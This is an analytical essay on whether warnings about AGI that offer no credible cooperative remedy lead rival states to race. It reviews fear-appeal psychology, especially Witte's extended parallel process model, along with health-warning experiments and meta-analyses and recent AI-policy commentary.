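# Fear appeals and AI danger: whether warnings without a credible remedy lead states to race

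## The claim that warnings without a remedy lead states to race

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move its audience to act. Campaigns against smoking and drunk driving use them, and psychologists have studied since the 1950s why some work and others fail. Much of this research concerns the remedy a message offers. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published a leading theory, the extended parallel process model, in which frightened people act on a danger if they see something useful to do about it and otherwise defend themselves against the fear. Some people who think about AI policy have applied this idea to governments. They claim that warnings about advanced AI lead rival states to race to build it if those states have no credible way to restrain it together.

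Suppose scientists tell a government that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, could kill its citizens, but nobody can point to an agreement that its rivals would keep. The government may disbelieve the scientists. It may try to build AGI first, because it thinks the danger is smaller in its own hands than in a rival's. Or it may try to negotiate an agreement. Anyone deciding whether to warn governments needs to know which response to expect. If governments usually race, a warning without a remedy adds to the danger, and there is a case for holding it back until there is a workable treaty to propose with it.

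### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on health campaigns. Worthington's *Fear Appeals*, a chapter of an open textbook on persuasion, distinguishes two judgements that an audience makes. Perceived threat is how severe people think the danger is and how likely they think it is to affect them. A smoker may accept that lung cancer kills and still believe that it happens to heavier smokers. Perceived efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). A poster of a diseased lung presents the same threat with or without the telephone number of a free clinic that hands out nicotine patches, but only the version with the number offers a remedy. Even that may do little for a smoker who thinks that patches work for other people and has given up on quitting himself.

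Worthington defines a fear appeal as a message that urges a specific action. Warnings about AGI often urge none, so the wider sense of the term, which covers messages with or without a remedy, fits them better. Threat and efficacy are both beliefs. If no minister believes a treaty would hold, the government is as much without a remedy as if there were no treaty, even if the belief is wrong.

Unlike a smoker, who can quit alone, a state cannot remove the danger of AGI by itself, because a rival may carry on after it stops. It needs collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can remove a danger that no member can remove alone. That belief depends on what the state thinks of the other members. A government could be sure that a ban on training the largest AI systems would work and that it could enforce the ban at home, and still see no remedy because it expects its rival to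 cheat.

Self-help is a state's reliance on its own power for safety, because no higher authority protects it. Racing is a form of self-help in which a state speeds up its own development of advanced AI to have it before a rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that such a race is generally in no one's interest, uses a stricter definition, in which the racer also gives safety a lower priority. The looser definition suits the claim better, because a government can try to be first without cutting corners on safety. It can, for example, raise spending on both AI and AI safety in the same budget.

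A cooperative path is an arrangement in which rival states would jointly restrain AI development, with a way to verify compliance. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, urges AI safety advocates to describe such a path alongside the drawbacks of a race, and to make it open enough to inspection that no rational state would prefer to build in secret. Whether such a path is available for AGI is disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes new models, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

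The United States and China have so far agreed to much less, and none of it slows AI development in either country. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release, and the two sides had also agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents have since agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

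### Who expects warnings to backfire, and why

The worry that warning people about AI would speed up its development is about as old as the organised effort to warn them. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) recalls asking two leaders of that effort in 2013 why they expected a publicity campaign to help, when it could inspire people to accelerate the research they feared. By his account, both knew the argument and thought the outcome entirely plausible. He predicts that if activists convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, it will drive research for military purposes rather than regulate AI to a halt. He thinks it has done this with every powerful new technology whose importance it grasped in the past hundred years.

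In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how such a warning can fail in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an essay on Cold Takes. In his example, someone wants to persuade a friend that hasty AI development is dangerous. He first explains how powerful AI could become, since the danger makes little sense otherwise. The friend takes in the power but not the danger, concludes that the right people or the right country must build AI first, and sets out to help them. Karnofsky worried especially about national security officials, whose attitude he imagined as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant instances but should not give examples, so readers cannot check the claim.

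For a time this worry shaped what people were willing to say. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, recalls that many in the field regarded approaching Washington about AGI as an "info hazard", meaning information that does harm by spreading. He considers the silence a mistake because it left many officials unaware that AGI might come soon. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus instead blames exaggeration. He argues that people who proclaimed that AGI was close helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival, which made the government want them.

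In each of these accounts, states race because officials hear that AI is powerful and want that power, not because the warnings lack a remedy. If the essay in Cold Takes is right about the mechanism, the solution is to explain how AI could turn on the people who build it, since that gives governments a reason not to hurry. If Marcus is right, the solution is a more sober forecast. A credible treaty is the solution only if governments race because they see no alternative.

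Soares denies that such warnings backfire at all. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he reports that the elected officials he has spoken with since mid-2023 respond far better to frank talk of superintelligence than to substitutes such as deepfakes. He adds that society will not stop a race it does not know about. His evidence is his own account of his meetings, and a good reception in a meeting may not lead to a change of policy. Still, it supports the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's anecdotes, which are no easier to verify.

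For the fear-appeal version of the claim to hold, a government that hears a warning without a remedy must race harder than it would have with no warning, and also harder than it would have if the warning had come with a credible way to cooperate. Landau-Taylor's forecast requires only the first comparison, since the state he describes might well race even if a treaty were available. A list of warned governments that raced would therefore not be enough to establish the fear-appeal version, because they might have raced anyway for trade or military advantage, and a remedy might have made no difference.

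### Four steps

The claim starts from a theory about individuals and ends in a prediction about states. Getting from one to the other takes four steps, each of which researchers can test:

1. People who are frightened of a danger and see no workable remedy react defensively.
2. They react in this way when the danger is AI.
3. Leaders and governments react in this way too.
4. The reaction of governments takes the form of racing.

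The argument requires every step to hold, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 24 per cent chance.

A defensive response reduces fear without reducing the danger. Witte calls this fear control, and examples include denying the danger, avoiding the subject and attacking the messenger. Danger control means acting to reduce the danger itself. A natural way to test the first step of the claim is to give two groups the same frightening message, add a remedy for only one of them, and compare their responses. If the group without a remedy was indifferent or looked for its own remedy, that would count against the claim.

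Warnings about AI may not work like warnings about smoking, because most people have no experience of the harm and experts disagree about whether it will come. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to rouse the public over AI risk, nevertheless asserts that people react badly to warnings of extinction because they avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with information that has no personal reference point. Avoiding reminders of death is a defensive response, but misjudging exponential growth would leave people with no fear to control. A warning about AI can therefore fail without supporting the theory.

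Applying the claim to governments rather than individuals is an even bigger step. Ministers and generals can be frightened, but they decide through staffs, intelligence agencies and budgets, usually over months. They also have more means to act than the people who fill in questionnaires. A president may be able to call another president about a danger that leaves ordinary citizens helpless. Some of those who expect warnings to backfire rely on a different precedent, the AI companies. *Book review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that early warnings from Yudkowsky's institute helped DeepMind find funding and inspired OpenAI, because people heard "dangerous" as "exciting" and wanted to get there first. But company founders hope to profit from what they build, so further argument is needed to show that a state would respond as they did.

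The psychology does not lead directly to the prediction that states will race. A government in denial about AGI would have no reason to hurry towards it. A government that races because it thinks AGI is real and deadly has accepted the warning, and may see being first as a remedy that will work, that it can carry out with its own money and engineers, and that requires no trust in a rival. Racing for that reason would be danger control, however badly judged, and a theory of how people defend themselves against fear would not explain it. Racing alone therefore does not show that a government was responding defensively. A historian would also need evidence of what its leaders believed and felt. Racing could also turn out to be common even if warnings without a remedy do not cause it. The forecast would then be right for the wrong reason, and a credible treaty might not help.

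### Three responses of a warned state

A warned state can respond with denial, self-help or cooperation. Denial includes rejecting the warning, avoiding thinking about it and discrediting the people who gave it. Fatalism also belongs in this category because it leaves the danger unaddressed; Beall describes members of Congress and officials who have given up and tell him it is too late to stop the race. Outside observers can easily confuse denial with racing, because a government that dismisses the danger may still build AI quickly for economic growth, and its spending will look much like that of a government building out of fear. The difference is whether the warning made the government speed up.

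Self-help includes more than racing. A state can deny chips to its rival, harden its power grid, spy on foreign laboratories or take control of its own. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, another LessWrong essay, expects governments to pursue AGI and to try to keep others from having it, which combines racing with obstructing rivals. A warned government that tightened export controls but did not accelerate its own programme would be practising self-help without racing, which would be a counterexample to the claim.

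Cooperation means seeking or joining a cooperative path. The same essay suggests that the United States and China might work together to stop AGI from spreading to third parties, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. This is a borderline case because such a bargain restrains other countries, and it counts as cooperation between the two rivals only to the extent that it also restrains them.

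States can mix the three, and so can their advisers. Beall says in one talk that no treaty could bind a superintelligence that had escaped human control, that America needs "complete mobilization", and that it probably needs a grand bargain on AGI with China. In the remarks The Straits Times reported, Bessent expected the two countries to compete for supremacy while working together on risk. Any test of the claim has to establish which way the balance moved after a warning and what part the lack of a remedy played.

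No single kind of evidence covers every step from an individual's fear to a state's decision to race. Controlled experiments with health warnings help show whether people become defensive when a warning offers no remedy. Studies of warnings about nuclear war and climate change examine the same question for dangers that no individual can remove, which makes them closer to the AI case. Experiments and surveys on AI itself address the question directly, though mostly with members of the public. Research on leaders helps show whether officials react as other people do, while theories of international politics help explain when states would race out of calculation, without any fear. Historical cases show what governments did when they learned of a common danger, but nobody can rerun them with a remedy added. The record of AI warnings from 2023 to 2026 concerns the relevant danger and states, but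 it is short, and the governments in it had other reasons to compete.

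## Theory: how a warning comes to be accepted or rejected

Psychologists took about forty years to develop the present form of the idea that people become defensive when a warning frightens them and offers no remedy. They proposed a series of theories, each meant to fix a fault in earlier ones. In the process they changed their minds about whether fear makes people act at all, which matters for any claim that frightened governments will race.

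### From one drive to two processes

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three ways in which people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people avoid thinking about the subject, turn against whoever delivers the message, or resist the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the danger. Janis later explained such reactions by treating fear as a drive, an unpleasant tension that people want to end. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) explains that people adopt the recommended action if it looks effective enough to end the fear, because the prospect of relief works as a reward. If the action looks useless, they get rid of the fear by ignoring or rejecting the message. Janis expected persuasion to follow an inverted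 U as fear increases, because too little fear gives people no reason to change and too much sets off their defences.

The curve was hard to test because nobody knew where its peak lay. Whether a more frightening leaflet worked better or worse, the result could fit the curve, because readers could be on either side of the peak. There was also little evidence that fear motivated people. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), behaviour appeared to be associated with beliefs about the seriousness of a disease, but not with emotional arousal.

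Howard Leventhal responded in 1970 by separating the emotion from the beliefs. In his model, a warning starts two parallel processes, danger control and fear control. A woman who finds a lump in her breast may book a scan, which deals with the danger, and then spend the evening drinking so as not to think about it, which deals with the fear. Neither response has to cause the other. But Leventhal did not specify when one process would dominate the other, so his model could not predict which response a given warning would produce.

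### Protection motivation theory

In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), Ronald Rogers proposed that three parts of a message matter: how bad the event is, how probable it is, and how well the protective response works. The audience judges each of these, and those judgements change attitudes.

Rogers at first multiplied a person's ratings of the threat's severity, its likelihood and the remedy's effectiveness. Suppose a smoker, using a scale from 0 to 1, rates the severity of lung cancer at 0.9, his chance of getting it at 0.5 and the effectiveness of quitting at 0.8. His motivation to protect himself is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If he comes to believe that quitting is useless, the last number falls to 0 and so does the product. In this version of the theory, a warning without a remedy produces no motivation to protect oneself, however frightening it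 is.

Studies did not support the multiplication. According to the National Cancer Institute, Rogers's 1983 revision added severity to likelihood instead, although he still expected threat and efficacy to interact. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) introduced the fourth belief, self-efficacy. They gave 153 undergraduate smokers made-up essays that varied the probability and seriousness of the harm, the effectiveness of quitting, and the reader's ability to control their smoking.

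Protection motivation theory also covers what people gain by ignoring a warning. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, include the rewards of carrying on as before in the appraisal of the threat, and the drawbacks of the protective action in the appraisal of coping. For a government, revenue and military strength are rewards of carrying on with AI, and having to admit foreign inspectors is a drawback of a treaty. A government could therefore believe a warning, feel little fear, and build AGI anyway because the rewards were large.

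People may reject a remedy that works if accepting it exposes them to something else they fear. Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, describe a pregnant woman in rural Namibia who told a focus group that she would rather her baby died than take a drug that could stop her passing on HIV. She could get the drug and afford it, but she was afraid that taking it, and feeding her baby formula, would make them both outcasts. A state might reject a treaty for a similar reason, if signing would expose it to a rival that cheats.

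### The extended parallel process model

By the 1980s fear had only a small role in these theories. In Rogers's revised version, it affected people only through their beliefs about the danger. Ferrara and colleagues add that earlier theorists concentrated on people who took the advice and grouped everyone else together as not having responded. That group could include a smoker who never noticed the anti-smoking posters and another who looked away every time he passed one. Both still smoke, but only the first needs to hear about the danger, since the second has already heard too much about it.

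Kim Witte built the extended parallel process model (EPPM) to explain when people accept a warning and when they reject it. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), she combined Leventhal's two processes, danger control and fear control, with Rogers's four beliefs about the threat and the remedy, and argued that fear itself leads people to reject a message. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) illustrates the model with skin cancer. A reader first judges how serious the disease is and how likely she is to get it. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there and the message has no effect. If the threat seems high, she becomes afraid and considers the remedy, sunscreen. If she believes that sunscreen works and that she can use it properly, she plans to wear it at the beach, which is danger control. If she believes it is already too late for her, she decides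 not to think about skin cancer because it scares her too much, which is fear control.

In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only their fear of it. These responses compete, so a man who copes with his fear of AIDS by denying that he could catch it is less likely to ask his partner to use a condom.

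Witte supposes that people weigh efficacy against threat, either deliberately or automatically, and that their response changes at a critical point, where threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People with great confidence in the remedy never reach this point, and the more threatened they feel, the readier they are to act. People with no confidence in it reach the point at once. Those in between act more readily as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. Their behaviour follows Janis's inverted U, but Witte also explains where the peak lies. It is at the critical point, so a better remedy moves it to a higher level of threat.

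When a message offers no remedy, Witte expects the audience to fall back on past experience and existing beliefs, so such a warning does not always leave people without hope. Officials who remember a successful arms-control treaty may see arms control as the remedy, while those who trust only their own country's strength may rely on that instead.

High or low threat combined with high or low efficacy gives four cells. Witte filled them with hazards from Paul Slovic's research on how the public sees risk:

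| | Low perceived efficacy | High perceived efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived threat** | Fear control: denial, avoidance, hostility to the message. Examples: reactor accidents, radioactive waste | Danger control: people take precautions. Examples: aviation, construction at height |
| **Low perceived threat** | No response. Examples: saccharin, water fluoridation | No response. Examples: bicycles, home swimming pools |

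She placed the hazards by using dread as a rough measure of threat and familiarity as a rough measure of efficacy, and conceded that the fit was imperfect. AGI is new, and many of those who warn about it dread it, so by the same reasoning it would belong with reactor accidents. But familiarity does not always mean efficacy, since people who live on a fault line know earthquakes well and still cannot stop them.

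People who have a remedy may still not act if they feel little threat, as happened with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because most thought their homes had less radon than average and underestimated its danger. Those who thought their home was likely to have a serious problem were more inclined to test.

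### Witte's diagnostic score

Someone designing a campaign would like to know in advance whether an audience is controlling danger or fear. An audience in danger control can hear about both the threat and the remedy. For an audience in fear control, Witte advises leaving out the threat and talking only about the remedy. To tell which is which, she proposed a score that she called the discriminating value:

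discriminating value = z(perceived efficacy) − z(perceived threat)

The z is a standardised score, which measures how many standard deviations a person's answers lie from the sample average. A positive value indicates danger control, a negative value indicates fear control, and zero is the critical point.

Witte gives two invented examples, using raw totals for simplicity. In the first, a person answers four questions about the threat of AIDS on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 6, 5, 7 and 4, a total of 22. The person's answers on the efficacy of condoms are 2, 1, 3 and 1, a total of 7. Subtracting the threat total from the efficacy total gives a score of 7 − 22 = −15, which indicates fear control. In the second example, the threat answers are the same, but the efficacy answers are 6, 5, 7 and 5, a total of 23. The score is then 23 − 22 = +1, which indicates danger control.

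Someone who gives the lowest possible answer, 1, to all four threat questions and totals 5 on efficacy also scores 5 − 4 = +1. This person sees no danger and has hardly any faith in the remedy, yet gets the same score as someone who is alarmed and capable. A householder in 1988 who dismissed the risk of radon but knew how easy it was to test for might have totalled 6 for threat and 26 for efficacy. His score of +20 would suggest strong danger control, although he was doing nothing. In Witte's theory, people have to feel a minimum of threat before they consider the remedy, but she never put a number on that minimum, and the formula leaves it out. Anyone using the score should therefore check the level of threat before subtracting it.

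Standardising creates a different problem, because it sets the average threat, the average efficacy and therefore the average discriminating value of any sample to zero. If a whole sample averaged 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy, a person with exactly those totals would score −15 (7 minus 22) on raw figures and 0 on standardised ones. Unless the scores are very lopsided, roughly half of any audience will appear to be in fear control, however frightened it is. In Witte's two pilot studies the split was 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. A survey of ministers scored this way would probably place some of them in fear control even if all of them were calm. Raw totals, which a University of Pittsburgh lecture slide recommends, avoid this problem, but using them means assuming that one point of threat weighs as much as one point of efficacy.

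Witte presented the pilot studies, which asked 40 and 146 students about AIDS and condoms, as illustrations rather than rigorous tests. Most of the averages differed in the direction she predicted, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. In one case, contrary to her prediction, students in the danger-control group were slightly more likely to dismiss the AIDS message as exaggerated or boring. She suggested that people who already protect themselves may see no need for another warning. Likewise, a government that dismisses a warning about AGI could be confident in its precautions, rightly or wrongly, rather than trying to escape its fear.

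### Objections to the model

Lucy Popova reviewed the research on the EPPM in 2012 and found that its concepts were well developed but that researchers measured some of them inconsistently. Of the model's 12 propositions, a few had never been explicitly tested and none had unequivocal support. She also questioned several of the model's assumptions, including its simple addition of different beliefs, its treatment of time and thresholds, and its neglect of what an audience already thinks. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, a recent study of pandemic reporting, still describes the EPPM as the predominant framework for understanding how people handle health warnings.

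Defenders can fairly reply that the theory allows for the audience's existing beliefs. Witte designed her score in 1995 because she thought most people had made up their minds about AIDS before any campaign reached them. Rimal and Real went further in 2003, in a framework that Ferrara and colleagues summarise, by treating perceived risk as a property of the person, not the message. They sort people into the responsive (high risk, high efficacy), the avoidant (high risk, low efficacy), the proactive (low risk, high efficacy) and the indifferent (low on both). This approach suits governments, which have intelligence reports and settled views of their rivals long before a scientist warns them.

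Accounts of fear appeals differ on what a frightening message does when it offers no remedy. If threat and efficacy add up, the message should still leave its audience readier to act than people who hear nothing. In the extended parallel process model (EPPM), as Ferrara and colleagues state it, people who feel threatened and helpless should be as ready to act as people who feel no threat. In Witte's 1995 account, efforts to control fear interfere with efforts to control the danger, so alarm without a remedy could leave people less willing to act than before. These predictions have very different implications for someone deciding whether to warn. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the additive version fitted the experiments best, though the National Cancer Institute regards how threat and efficacy combine as an open question. It cites Neil Weinstein's point that comparisons between groups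 can easily miss a multiplicative relationship in samples of fewer than 400 people.

The theory's defenders have weaker answers on thresholds and time. The theory gives no figure for the minimum level of threat, so a researcher can always explain a failed warning by saying that the audience was not frightened enough. A person reading a leaflet may appraise threat and efficacy in a minute, while a government may spend a year on each, and its ministers may change between the two appraisals.

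A different objection, from terror management theory, is that fear of death is unlike other fears. According to Demirtaş-Madran's account of the theory, people control their terror of death through self-esteem and their cultural worldview, the shared beliefs that make life seem meaningful. When they are consciously thinking about death, they use proximal defences: they push the thought away, deny that they are vulnerable, or take up healthier habits to postpone dying. Once the thought has moved to the edge of awareness, they use distal defences, such as holding more tightly to their worldview and doing things that make them feel valuable. Whether distal defences make people safer depends on their worldview. For example, a driver who takes pride in speed may drive faster after a reminder of death.

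Hunt and Shehryar (2022), in *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, compared the EPPM with a model based on terror management in an experiment in which participants reported the same level of fear. The EPPM predicted how persuasive messages were when they threatened arrest or serious injury. When the messages threatened death, the terror management model predicted better, and ego involvement (how much the behaviour mattered to people's sense of who they were) best predicted their reactions. A single experiment does not overturn the EPPM, and a defender could reply that pushing away the thought of death closely resembles fear control. Distal defences fit the EPPM less easily, because people can use them without thinking about the danger or the remedy.

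Warnings about AGI often concern mass death or extinction, so this objection applies directly to them. It also suggests how a defensive reaction could lead to racing. After a warning of extinction, an official who finds meaning in national greatness might become keener to see the country win, while one who takes pride in diplomacy might become keener on a treaty. Terror management theory alone gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, and separate evidence would be needed to show that an official's worldview affects national policy.

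### What the model predicts for a state

Witte's model, the EPPM, describes how individuals respond to warnings. Researchers have since applied it to officials, as in *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza*, but the workers in that study answered for themselves and not for their agencies. Researchers have also extended the model to problems that people face together. Smith, Ferrara and Witte added collective efficacy and stigma to help explain who would take in orphans or people living with HIV, and interviewed 400 people near a mission hospital in Andara, Namibia. Suppose that a government can appraise threat and efficacy as a person does. If it believes that AGI could kill its citizens and sees nothing that it or anyone else can do about it, the EPPM predicts that it will deny the danger, avoid the subject or become hostile to those who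 raise it, but not that it will start a crash programme to build AGI.

A government that takes the warning seriously and races is engaging in danger control through a different remedy, one that it can carry out alone. Witte's model doesn't include a choice between remedies because a health campaign usually recommends only one. Suppose a cabinet totals 24 for the threat of AGI and 8 for the efficacy of a treaty. Subtracting the raw threat total from the raw efficacy total gives −16, which indicates fear control. If the questionnaire instead asks about building AGI first, and the cabinet totals 26 for the efficacy of that, the score is +2, which indicates danger control. The same ministers, with the same level of fear, fall on different sides of the critical point depending on which remedy the researcher asks about.

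The claim that a missing treaty leads to a race therefore also requires that governments which see no joint remedy believe they can protect themselves alone. The EPPM does not supply this premise, which is more plausible for the United States or China than for a country with no leading AI company and few advanced chips. Such a country would have little faith in either remedy, and the model would predict denial or fatalism. If the missing remedy alone caused racing, weak states should be as eager to race as strong ones. Protection motivation theory at least includes the rewards and drawbacks that a strong state would compare, but whether racing would benefit that state depends on what its rival does, which is a question for theories of strategy.

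Witte's examples show that whether a reaction counts as defensive can depend on the remedy a researcher has in mind. She counts angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a defensive reaction. But the protesters may hope to close the reactor, which would remove the danger. She also cites a French opinion poll taken after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when European authorities were reassuring the public that their own reactors were safe. Near the power stations at Chinon and Civaux, only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43 per cent asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. Many of these people were looking for a remedy, and a government that has heard a warning about AGI may look for one too.

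One possible defence of the psychological version of the claim is that racing is a form of fear control. Witte writes that frightened people may lash out at those they blame for a threat, and a race might be a way of lashing out at a rival. In her pilot studies, however, she measured this hostility as a feeling that the message was manipulative, which has little to do with building anything. A better defence is that ministers protect themselves by believing that AGI would be deadly in a rival's hands but safe in theirs. That would be denial of part of the danger, and it would make racing feel like a solution. Such denial is hard to tell from an honest mistake, but a defensive belief should grow stronger after a frightening warning and weaken when someone offers a credible alternative, whereas an honest mistake should change in response to technical evidence.

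If racing is danger control, the order in which a government hears about the danger of racing and the case for a treaty could matter a great deal. Explaining that AGI might turn on whoever builds it would lower the government's confidence in racing. If it still had no confidence in a treaty, it would then see no remedy, and the EPPM would predict denial rather than restraint.

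## Controlled experiments: health warnings with and without a remedy

Experiments on health warnings test the first step of the claim, that frightened people who see no workable remedy react defensively. Some compare the same warning with and without a remedy, and others compare a warning with no warning. Both comparisons are needed to decide whether to stay silent until a treaty is ready, because a warning without a remedy might work less well than one with a remedy but still better than silence. In that case, the sensible course is to warn now and keep looking for a remedy.

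### Individual experiments

In 1953 Janis and Feshbach gave pupils at an American high school an illustrated talk on dental hygiene, in versions that ranged from mild to gruesome. A week later they asked the pupils how they were looking after their teeth. After the mildest talk, a net 36 per cent had moved towards the recommended care, against 8 per cent after the most frightening one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the mild talk also produced a larger and more lasting change in attitudes. But every version recommended the same care, so the experiment tested how much fear a message should contain, not whether it needs a remedy.

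Later research has not confirmed that strong fear does harm. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, collected 21 samples in which researchers had used at least three levels of fear, and compared the highest level with the middle one. The average difference in *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, was −0.05 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so the most frightening messages worked about as well as the moderate ones. Janis's inverted U may still apply within one person, since Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, note that the curve appears when researchers follow the same people through different levels of fear.

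In the 1960s Howard Leventhal and his colleagues tried to persuade students at Yale to have a tetanus injection. Some students read a frightening booklet and others a milder one. Half of each group also received a specific plan, with a campus map showing the health centre, the times it gave injections, and a request to find a free moment in their week. About 28 per cent of those with a plan had the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those without, and the choice of booklet made little difference. Some fear seems to have been necessary, because students who received the plan without frightening material did not go. Both booklets recommended the injection, so the students without a plan also knew of a remedy, but they had no easy way to start. For a government, the equivalent of the map might be a date and an agenda for talks, rather than a general assurance that a treaty would help.

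Maddux and Rogers had 153 smokers read an essay and measured their intentions to quit, not whether they quit. Smokers intended more firmly to quit when the essay described the harm as likely, quitting as effective, or the reader as capable of quitting. The last of these, self-efficacy, had the strongest influence, and its effect depended partly on what the essay said about the other two.

Two experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection conflict on whether a frightening message needs a remedy. Wong and Cappella (2009) showed people anti-smoking advertisements. When the advertisements offered little efficacy, more threatening ones did not raise intentions to quit (*d* = −0.01, 277 people). When they offered a lot, more threatening ones raised intentions substantially (0.81, 278 people). Wurtele and Maddux (1987) urged women to exercise. A more threatening text raised their intentions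 most when it said nothing about efficacy (1.42) and slightly less when it covered both response efficacy and self-efficacy (1.22). The effect was 0.75 with response efficacy alone and −0.11 with self-efficacy alone. Each of these four figures comes from only 40 women and could be wrong by 0.6 or more in either direction, so the advertising study deserves more weight. The threat did not backfire in either experiment when the remedy was weak or missing.

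*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) describes an experiment that used videos from a Red Cross online course on heart disease, cancer, lung disease and diabetes. The 230 participants, most of them in Mexico, all had at least one unhealthy habit. One group of 79 saw only the videos about the harm. Another 67 saw the same videos and then received coping information, which explained that the diseases were preventable and gave practical tips, such as how to do squats. The remaining 84 received the coping information before the videos. The three groups did not differ reliably in their intentions to change, or in how much they avoided the subject, denied the danger or explained it away.

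One likely reason is that the participants already had a remedy in mind, since most people know that exercise is good for them. Perceived efficacy averaged 17.55 out of 20, which left the tips little room to raise it. The sample may also have been too small, as Moussaoui and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who avoided thinking about the diseases had weaker intentions to change (a correlation of −0.52), and those who were confident in the remedy had stronger ones (0.31). Perceived threat had almost no relation to intentions. The avoidance fits the EPPM, but the direction of cause is unclear, since a smoker who doesn't want to quit may avoid the subject for that reason.

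The same participants seemed to combine denial with slightly stronger intentions to change, and Moussaoui and colleagues suggest that defensive reactions may not always hinder people. However, their denial scale is weak evidence for this. The average score was 3.86 out of 5, which would mean that most participants thought the information was exaggerated but planned to follow it anyway. Denial scores also fell as scores on the other two defences rose. Both results would make sense if the scale was reversed, so that higher scores meant less denial.

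A government's response to a warning about AGI might depend on whether it hears first about the danger or about a treaty. Moussaoui and colleagues found no effect of order, and the earlier experiments they review had mixed results. In one, by Brown and West, very distressing messages worked better with the remedy first, and milder ones with the threat first. In another, by Skilbeck and colleagues, dieters who heard the threat first followed the instructions better after two weeks, but the advantage was gone by the fourth week.

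### The meta-analyses

Because single experiments conflict, much of the argument relies on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many. In an influential 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Allen found that strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. This is the best support in the health research for the first step of the claim. However, Bigsby and Albarracín criticise the way Witte and Allen combined threat and efficacy. Witte and Allen counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either or both kinds of efficacy information, and they used an ordinary analysis of variance although a version designed for meta-analysis was available.

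*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) set much stricter conditions. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended. In the six studies that qualified, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. Witte's model predicts this interaction, though six studies are a small basis for it.

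Tannenbaum and colleagues covered far more research, with 127 articles, 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a less frightening one, a neutral one or no message. The researchers averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score for each sample, counting any movement towards the message's advice as positive. The overall effect was 0.29, so the average person in the frightened groups scored higher than about 61 per cent of people in the comparison groups.

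Bigsby and Albarracín later left out attitudes and examined efficacy information more closely, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They separated messages that ignore the remedy from messages that disparage it, which previous reviewers had treated as the same. They also looked at 19 comparisons in which everyone received a frightening message and researchers deliberately varied the efficacy information.

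| Meta-analysis | What the effect compares | Outcome | *d* (number of comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Messages with and without a statement that the remedy works | Intention | 0.34 (24) |
| Witte and Allen | The same | Behaviour | 0.26 (12) |
| Peters and colleagues | More threat against less, when efficacy is high | Behaviour | 0.31 (6) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | More fear against less or none, in messages with an efficacy statement | Attitude, intention and behaviour | 0.43 (92) |
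| Tannenbaum and colleagues | The same, in messages without one | Attitude, intention and behaviour | about 0.21 (156) |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | More fear against less or none, in messages that say the remedy works | Intention and behaviour | 0.35 (81) |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The same, in messages that do not say whether it works | Intention and behaviour | 0.18 (60) |
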